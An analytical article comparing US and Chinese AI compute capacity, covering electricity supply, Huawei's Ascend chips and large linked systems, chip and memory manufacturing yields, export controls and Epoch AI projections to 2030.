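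Local opposition adds to the delays. Li cites research by Data Center Watch and Carbon Direct finding that residents had blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025, and more than $130 billion in a later count. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) argues that Democrat Gina Hinojosa's victory in the Texas governor's race has made policy less certain in a state with many planned sites.

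China builds electricity infrastructure faster than the United States. Flowers and Thompson report that an onshore wind farm takes two years to develop in China and five in the United States, and that a large solar plant takes half as long in China. Transformers also arrive much sooner there. David Fishman, a Shanghai consultant at the Lantau Group, told Bloomberg that connecting a new data center to the grid is "a non-issue in China".

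China has no national shortage of electricity, but developers on its busiest grids can wait about as long for a connection as developers in the United States. In northern Hebei, near Beijing, data centers already use more than 10% of the electricity. Wang Zesen, a researcher at the local grid company's institute, told Yicai that connecting a site there to a substation of 220 kilovolts or more takes at least three to five years. The largest AI campuses need connections at such voltages. Wood Mackenzie expects Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang to be the three provinces using the most data center power by 2030.

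### The claim that power will decide the race

Xie argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminum, so their price will soon depend on what they cost to run. He considers electricity the main cost, so he expects the country with the cheapest power to win. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies reach a similar conclusion. Christopher Wood, its head of equity research, told *Fortune* that China "basically has unlimited access to cheap energy" while the United States faces a huge bottleneck.

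The argument fails at its third step because electricity is a small part of the cost. Even if competition cut server prices by 70%, electricity would make up only 12% of the total yearly cost at Epoch AI's site. Xie's price for Chinese solar power, about 2 cents per kWh, covers only daytime power and is well below the 3.6 cents that Dardour and colleagues report.

Another version of the argument is that the United States has the chips but not enough electricity to run them all. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds its own data centers, predicted in January 2026 that the world would soon produce more chips than it could turn on, "except for China". OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap" and asked it to get power plants built faster. Li makes the same point for Chinese readers and compares US electricity to the shortest stave of a barrel, which limits how much water the barrel can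 hold.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a more limited claim. He describes AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and says that China has twice as much energy as the United States. In his account, the other four layers, including chips, still matter.

The barrel comparison also counts against Li's argument, because chips are the input that limits China most. Electricity could still decide the race if the American power shortage became severe enough to offset China's lack of chips.

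### Empty halls and distant users

Cheap power has not been enough to keep Chinese data centers busy. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, citing Chinese media, reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build, often in remote places with cheap electricity. Many of these sites were designed for training, but demand then shifted toward inference, which operators prefer to run near users.

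The glut may have shrunk since then. Electricity use at the eight national computing hubs has grown by about 40% a year over the past three years, and Xinhua reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have data operations in Zhongwei. Alibaba and Tencent report a shortage of advanced chips, which can exist alongside half-empty buildings because older or poorly connected chips can't do the work those companies need.

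Distance also limits how much of the cheap power Chinese firms can use. Flowers and Thompson found in 2025 that data centers were still concentrated around coastal cities, though construction was spreading north and inland. Training and jobs that nobody is waiting for can run anywhere. Services that must respond quickly are harder to move, and firms that run them on the coast pay coastal electricity prices.

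Investment in western China is growing, but from a base that is small by American standards. In August 2026 two cities in Inner Mongolia, Hohhot and Ulanqab, signed deals for 13 projects worth $20.3 billion with companies including ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon. Some of the money is for chip testing and equipment factories. Even if all of it went to data centers, it would pay for only about half a gigawatt at Epoch AI's estimate of American costs.

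### How much the American delays matter

There seems to be no reliable count of the AI capacity that the United States has lost to power shortages. The $130 billion of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed gives a rough idea of scale. That is about 3.4 gigawatts if the figure includes servers, at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, or about 9 gigawatts if it covers only buildings and their equipment. Either amount is large next to the 30 gigawatts that would run all the AI chips sold by 2025, but some of these projects will open eventually, and some are not for AI.

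Large American sites are still opening. Quartz (2026), citing Epoch AI, reported that five data centers of at least 1 gigawatt should come online in 2026, with xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis aiming to reach that size in 12 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Individual projects are progressing unevenly. OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects the program's American sites to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

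American developers can also pay to avoid the queue. Li reports that Amazon is developing a site in Texas with its own 7.65-gigawatt gas plant, separate from the public grid. Such plants can be worth building even when their power is expensive. Doubling the price of electricity at Epoch AI's site would cost an extra $590 million a year, or about $3 billion over five years, which is about as much as leaving the servers and network equipment idle for six months would cost. Developers can also avoid the turbine shortage by building solar plants with batteries, which they can usually finish within one to two years of getting permits and a grid connection.

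A delay at one site does not necessarily reduce total American compute. If a project in Virginia has to wait, its owner can install the chips in Texas or abroad, as long as some site has power. The price of AI servers suggests this is happening. If chips were piling up in warehouses for lack of electricity, as Musk predicted, sellers would probably have to cut prices, but the newest racks cost about twice as much as the previous generation. More expensive memory explains part of the rise, so prices are only indirect evidence.

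The shortage could worsen later in the decade. BloombergNEF expects demand from AI to exceed supply in some American markets by 2030, and a gas turbine with a wait of five to seven years would arrive in 2031 at the earliest if ordered today.

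## Making up for weaker chips with more chips and more power

China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use, so it can run systems that use extra power to make up for weaker chips. Huawei builds such systems by linking hundreds or thousands of its chips, each much slower than an Nvidia chip, into one large machine.

The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Engineers split them across many chips, which sit idle while waiting for one another's results. Manufacturers therefore connect a limited group of chips, called a scale-up domain, with their fastest network and use slower links between groups. A group of weaker chips must be larger to reach the same total speed, which makes its network harder to build.

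### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the rack in Epoch AI's cost model. It joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 cabinets, 12 for chips and four for network switches. Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its rack with copper, but Huawei has to connect its cabinets with optical fiber, which takes 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. Chinese firms lead the world in transceivers, so China's manufacturing scale contributes directly to the system's compute.

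*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the two systems. The table combines the paper's ratios with the chips' specifications.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit compute (thousand trillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1 |
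| Power | 560 kilowatts | 137 kilowatts | 4.1 |
| Power per unit of compute | | | 2.5 |

heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts the power ratio at just under four, which would make the power per unit of compute about 2.3 times Nvidia's.

Patel and colleagues argue that this penalty hardly matters in a country with "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". China has enough power to run many times the chips it has, so it can use less efficient ones without having to run fewer of them.

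They also found that the CloudMatrix depends heavily on foreign parts. Huawei got most of the 910C's processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, in violation of US sanctions, and the HBM came from Samsung. The system is good evidence of Huawei's skill in networking, but weaker evidence of what Chinese chip factories can supply.

### The systems that followed

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has been in mass production since early 2026, and the 950DT, which has faster memory, is due in the last quarter of the year. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 8,192 of these chips in 160 cabinets. Notebookcheck gives its peak speed as 8 exaflops (8 million trillion operations per second) at 8-bit precision, compared with 1.2 exaflops for one of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks. The SuperPoD has nearly seven times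 the compute of the Nvidia rack but uses 114 times as many chips.

The next table converts both generations into H100-equivalents. The SuperPoD's power is an estimate based on Epoch AI's projection for a new building at Huawei's Horinger site, which implies about 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

| System | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 137 kilowatts | 1,300 |
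| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | 560 kilowatts | 520 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 610 | 220 kilowatts | 2,750 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,000 | about 15 megawatts | about 275 |

On these figures, the gap in compute per megawatt has grown from about 2.5 times to about ten, because Nvidia's figure doubled in one generation while Huawei's fell by almost half. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip roadmap, the 950 has much less processor silicon than the 910C, with two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each instead of about 665. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC probably makes most of the new chips, and larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect.

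Because of the conversion, the table also understates how much the 950 improves on the older 910C in practice. The 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed. The 950 can calculate in 8 bits, which many models now use.

A larger group of chips is also harder to use well. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod, and eight pods in total. Data for a distant chip crosses several shared links, any of which can become congested. Software can reduce congestion by assigning the tasks that communicate most to nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

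Huawei is planning even larger systems, with 15,488 chips and 120 exaflops, presumably at 4-bit precision. But *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers at home.

### Horinger, measured from orbit

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI researchers Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the three largest AI sites in China.

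The estimate comes from counting and measuring the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, because a building can't run more servers than it can cool. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. About 76% of the racks in the area are occupied, which reduces the figure to 216 megawatts. The three buildings already in operation account for 170 of those. Blurred fan blades in one image were a sign that the cooling was running.

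The researchers estimated which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100-equivalents per 910C, the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* also gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The American column below describes Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt model site, filled with GB200 racks that provide 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

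| | Horinger | American site |
|---|---|---|
| Power for servers and networking | 170 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1.3 million |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,300 |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $38 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $29,000 |

Horinger needs about 2.7 times as much power for the same compute. Comparing it with a real American site gives a similar result. Epoch AI lists 250,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026, when about 0.3 gigawatts was running. If the 0.3 gigawatts includes cooling, and the site's peak power is 1.4 times what its servers and network equipment use, Abilene had about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of that equipment.

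The cost comparison is much less reliable. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger come to about $38 billion per gigawatt at every stage of construction, from the first building in 2025 to the expansion planned for 2028. Its figure for an American site is the same, so it seems to have multiplied Horinger's power by an American price. If so, the $79,000 figure reflects the same power penalty and is little evidence of what Huawei paid.

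Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The 950DT provides half an H100-equivalent of computing power and the B300 about 2.5. At those prices, Huawei's computing power costs about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's $16,000, though nobody outside the industry knows the real price of the 950DT.

### What the extra chips use up

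Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would need about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs to match it, since each counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 to all its customers combined by the end of March 2026. China could find the power for such a site much more easily than the chips. At Horinger's efficiency, the servers and network would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, less than 3% of the average output of the solar and wind plants that China added in 2025.

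Using many weak chips takes more electricity, which China has in abundance, but also more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it is short of. HBM is currently the main limit on Huawei's chip output. Huawei's CloudMatrix has 3.6 times the HBM of an Nvidia rack but only 1.7 times the compute, so each unit of compute takes 2.2 times as much memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei's, and expects the difference to reach nine times in 2028.

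Huawei partly works around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using different chips for the two stages of answering a request. In the first stage, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but little memory bandwidth. In the second, decode, it writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, which takes less calculation but much more bandwidth. Huawei recommends the 950PR for prefill and gives it a cheaper, slower memory that Epoch AI thinks Chinese factories can make in volume. It saves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode.

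### Serving models and training them

The number of Huawei chips needed to replace one Nvidia chip depends heavily on the job. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's GB300:

| Measure | Huawei chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

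Inference suits Huawei's chips because decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where they differ least from Nvidia's. The gap in electricity use also shrinks. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, while the older 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. These estimates come from a model of the hardware, so measurements could change them. If they hold, a Chinese firm serving users on 950DTs would use almost no extra energy per token, and abundant electricity would help it less than with the 910C.

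Very large groups of chips also help with mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialized parts and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the parts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and computes less. The chips then exchange many messages, but Huawei reports that 96% of them are only two bytes long, so modest links are enough.

Training needs more computation, and all the chips must repeatedly combine their results, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Huawei reported that a carefully tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, before counting time lost to failures.

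Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146, and about five days on as many GB300s. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the Huawei run would use about 105 million kilowatt-hours before cooling. That would cost about $5 million at the 5 cents per kilowatt-hour charged in western China, while the chips would cost about $1 billion. Electricity is a minor expense even for chips this inefficient, and the bigger drawback is that the run would tie up 50,000 scarce chips for seven weeks.

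### Chinese models on Chinese chips

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has tried both training and running models on Huawei's hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said that its whole line of linked systems could run the model. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that DeepSeek would be short of capacity to serve V4 until Ascend 950 systems arrived in the second half of the year.

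Those systems are now in use. On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling a large share of user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, which is fast.

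Much of the speed comes from caching, which lets the system reuse its earlier work on the text when a user continues a long conversation. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input came from this cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. DeepSeek has not released the software that manages the cache across machines, so other firms may not reach the same speed with the published code.

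DeepSeek also disclosed revenue of 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 叶 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. An Ascend 950 uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour at western Chinese prices. A company earning that much from each chip has much more reason to seek additional chips than cheaper power.

The evidence on training is thinner. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this plausible. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. The usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token gives a total of about 10²⁵ operations, which such a cluster could finish in about 33 days. Meituan has not disclosed how long the training took. The model performs about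 as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

The same month, Z.ai, which US sanctions bar from buying Nvidia chips, released GLM-5.2, reportedly trained entirely on Ascend hardware. The model topped the rankings of open-weight models, which anyone can download, within a week. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has since begun operating a 1-gigawatt data center on Chinese chips. A gigawatt could power about 650,000 910Cs, more than two-thirds of all that Huawei had sold by March, so the site probably has much less compute than it has power to run. Even when full, it would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as many as Colossus 2.

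Domestic chips can also help with training indirectly. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese government-affiliated institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that moving inference to them would free more advanced chips for developing the next generation of models. It takes three to five Huawei chips to replace one Nvidia chip in inference but eight to ten in training, so a firm with both gets more total work from them by using Huawei chips for inference and Nvidia chips for training. The gain depends on how many Nvidia chips Chinese firms still use for inference, which they don't publish.

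## Learning curves in chip and memory manufacturing

China has more than enough power for its AI chips, but not enough chips. Chip factories improve with experience, as solar factories did, so part of Huawei's disadvantage should shrink as its suppliers gain experience. The rest of the disadvantage comes from machines and memory that Chinese firms can't freely buy.

### How a chip factory learns

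A chip factory prints circuits on round silicon wafers 30 centimeters across and cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Dust and small errors in the process ruin some of them. The share that works is the yield, and the simplest formula for it is

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area in square centimeters and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. The formula assumes that defects land at random. A die works only if no fatal defect lands on it, and the chance of that falls quickly as the die gets bigger.

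Experience lowers the defect density, D, as engineers examine failed dies, trace faults to particular machines or steps, correct them and check the next batch. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so a higher yield lowers the cost of each working die.

The table shows how halving the defects affects Huawei's Ascend 910C and the newer 950, which both use two dies per chip. It excludes partial dies at the wafer's edge.

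| | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 | Chips per wafer at 0.2 | Chips per wafer at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (665 mm² dies) | 26% | 51% | 14 | 27 |
| Ascend 950 (400 mm² dies) | 45% | 67% | 40 | 59 |

The starting value of 0.2 is only an example. In its September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that density, 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work.

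This arithmetic probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies when it began relying on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC instead of Taiwan's TSMC. At 0.2 defects, the smaller die yields 70% more working silicon per wafer, but the chip is weaker. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the 950's lower performance may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume.

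Halving the defects nearly doubles the number of 910Cs per wafer, which cuts the cost of their dies by almost half. At a 20% learning rate, output would have to double three times to reduce the cost by about as much. But yield can't exceed 100%, so a factory that starts at 45% can multiply its output per wafer by at most 2.2 by improving yield. Solar modules, by comparison, became 96% cheaper over three decades. Chipmakers have made their largest long-run gains by shrinking transistors, which fits more of them into each square millimeter.

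### Why memory sets Huawei's output

Huawei isn't short of processor dies at the moment. At 40 chips per wafer, making 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would take about 3,100 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, so Huawei would need only about 5% of it. The paper calculates that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but about 300,000 if it had to rely on HBM from Chinese factories.

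Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's chip output from its memory supply. It adds up the memory available from each source, allows for packaging losses, and divides by the amount each chip needs. The median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese factories can make | 380,000 |
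| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute, or 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals. The estimates of smuggled memory are the weakest because they rely on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and a guessed price. However, leaving out all the smuggled memory would lower Huawei's total by less than a fifth, which would barely change the comparison.

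Huawei can't repeat part of this output because it relied on foreign HBM from a stockpile. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to get its HBM from Chinese factories or smugglers.

The shortage is also raising prices. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of the 950PR had risen from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 since the start of the year, and the older 910C had also become more expensive. Huawei's cumulative output of Ascend chips will roughly double in 2026, which at a 20% learning rate would lower costs by a fifth, but the cost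 of memory has far outweighed any such gain.

The new price of the 950DT is nearly twice what Epoch AI assumed. At that price, the chip's computing power costs about $75,000 per H100-equivalent, more than four times as much as on Nvidia's B300.

### How fast Chinese memory can improve

HBM is a stack of memory dies, usually eight or twelve, that must all work together. If each layer has a 95% chance of being good and properly attached, 66% of eight-layer stacks work and 54% of twelve-layer stacks do. At 99% per layer, the figures are 92% and 89%. Small improvements per layer therefore greatly increase the share of working stacks, and a new manufacturer has more to gain from practice in HBM than in processors.

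CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, is the main candidate to supply Huawei with HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates in its model. On that path, CXMT's cumulative HBM output would grow about sevenfold in the two years after 2026, or nearly three doublings. With a 20% learning rate, its unit costs would fall by almost half. HBM is the part of the chip industry where China's position most resembles its early years in solar, with a small base, fast growth and a customer for every unit.

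New capacity takes time to produce chips, however. Epoch AI assumes that finishing an accelerator takes five months from the start of its memory wafer, and that CXMT does not reach the rates in SemiAnalysis's figures until December. Together these assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

Recent reports suggest that even this may be too high. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese memory firms were having a record year but that none was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand and doesn't name the memory's manufacturer. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which US rules bar from sale to China. Huawei has reportedly asked some of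 these customers to find the memory themselves. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes. A broker quoted in it put the price of one unit of a recent type of HBM at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

Other analysts are more optimistic. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes CXMT as already shipping an equivalent of HBM3E, which SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024, and calls the gap "one cycle, not one decade". Downing's account casts doubt on whether CXMT is shipping such memory, at least in large volumes. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean chips now in mass production. A new design can improve the specifications of Chinese HBM, but factories still have to learn to manufacture it.

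China's progress in ordinary memory is easier to see. 김 (2026), in *中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*, calls the expansion of CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC the largest unknown in global memory supply for 2027. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's total capacity to nearly double, from 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 490,000 in 2030. Analysts cited by Epoch AI now expect it to triple by 2030. Ordinary memory lines are the starting point for HBM lines, though converting them requires more equipment.

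CXMT also hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and foreign toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught it parts of the process. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are now competing to do the stacking, much as Chinese suppliers once competed to serve solar factories.

### What volume can't fix

Shrinking transistors depends on lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times longer, so it has to expose the same layer several times with different patterns to draw fine details. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and can introduce defects, so the lack of EUV also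 slows yield learning.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead until 2030, because SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20% while TSMC's density also improves. Making a hundred times as many wafers would greatly reduce defects at a SMIC factory, but its transistors would still be about half as dense as TSMC's.

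Chinese firms bought solar production lines abroad, but they can buy only some chipmaking tools there. Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese factories can still get some ASML machines that are good enough for SMIC's 7-nanometer processes, and that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American restrictions months late or not at all. Chinese firms have used those delays to order years' worth of equipment.

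China is also trying to make the machines itself. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that the first units were due this year at SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

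The forecast could still prove right, since five machines are far from commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. Chinese toolmakers do much better in etching and depositing thin layers of material. Lithography machines are unlikely to have a steep learning curve because they are complex and factories build them in small numbers. At five a year, cumulative output would take three more years to double twice.

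China's EUV work is much further from producing chips. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a 15-watt light source that a Shanghai start-up presented in October. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source exposes fewer wafers an hour. The prototype is three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of the machine. Epoch AI expects no useful Chinese EUV machines before 2030.

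Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking two or more layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small, produce little heat and are made by the tens of millions, to gain manufacturing experience before it attempts an AI chip. If 70% of the phone dies are good, about half of two-die stacks work. With the same number of defects per square millimeter, fewer than 2% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Huawei plans to use the method in its Ascend AI chips in 2030.

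Chinese firms can buy most of the equipment for stacking layers of circuits, as they once could for making solar panels. Export controls largely don't cover the machines that bond the layers, and China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of that year. But Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits in 2028, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips will then hold nearly four times as many transistors per square millimeter as Huawei's.

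### Projections to 2030

Huawei plans to launch its 960DT chip in early 2027 and its 960PR in the third quarter, ahead of the late-2027 date in its previous roadmap, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the planned improvement at seven times over two generations, mainly from larger packages and from circuits better suited to the low-precision arithmetic that new models use. But Nvidia is also improving. Its best chip has about seven times the peak speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the difference to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

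Epoch AI modeled what Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM to see whether greater volume could compensate. It then split Nvidia's lead into the part due to more usable memory and the part due to more computing per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
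| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The first row shows fast learning and expansion at Chinese memory factories. The second shows Nvidia's better chips offsetting much of that gain. In 2028 Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, Huawei's share would be 3.2%.

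The ninefold advantage in 2028 is uncertain because it assumes Nvidia will cut the memory on its largest chip to about 256 gigabytes to save scarce HBM. If Nvidia uses more memory per chip, it will make fewer chips from the same supply and the gap will be narrower.

Smuggling could raise Huawei's output more than anything Chinese factories do before 2029. If Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM as Chinese suppliers gave it in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Stan's broker quoted $4,000 per unit. If a unit is a stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes, the gray-market price is already over $100 per gigabyte, and the memory would cost around $300 billion or more.

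China's best case comes at the end of the decade. If Chinese firms reach 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in one industry estimate, and devote 30% to HBM, they would have 18 times their HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei's output would have grown more than tenfold in two years and, though still far behind Nvidia's, would be large enough to supply frontier AI companies.

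### Do the controls speed up Chinese learning?

Some opponents of the controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that they speed China's move toward self-reliance. In learning-curve terms, each chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is a sale for Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker, which gains revenue for research and experience in production. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes the same mechanism in Chinese industry generally, where a protected home market gives firms enough demand to cut costs, fund research and justify larger factories. Reuters puts China's AI chip market at $50 billion and reports that domestic firms gained from the gap the controls left.

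Software may gain as much as hardware. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding faults in them. Chinese AI companies now have to run more work on Ascend chips, so they are finding the faults in Huawei's tools. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the chips' real performance faster than their specifications suggest. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

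A captive market helps only a firm that couldn't otherwise sell its output, and Huawei already sells every chip it can make. It has postponed foreign sales for lack of supply and is raising its prices. More Chinese demand can't give it more production experience until it has more memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM and more than 5 million with unlimited HBM, which implies that the controls on memory have reduced its production experience far more than the controls on Nvidia's chips have increased it.

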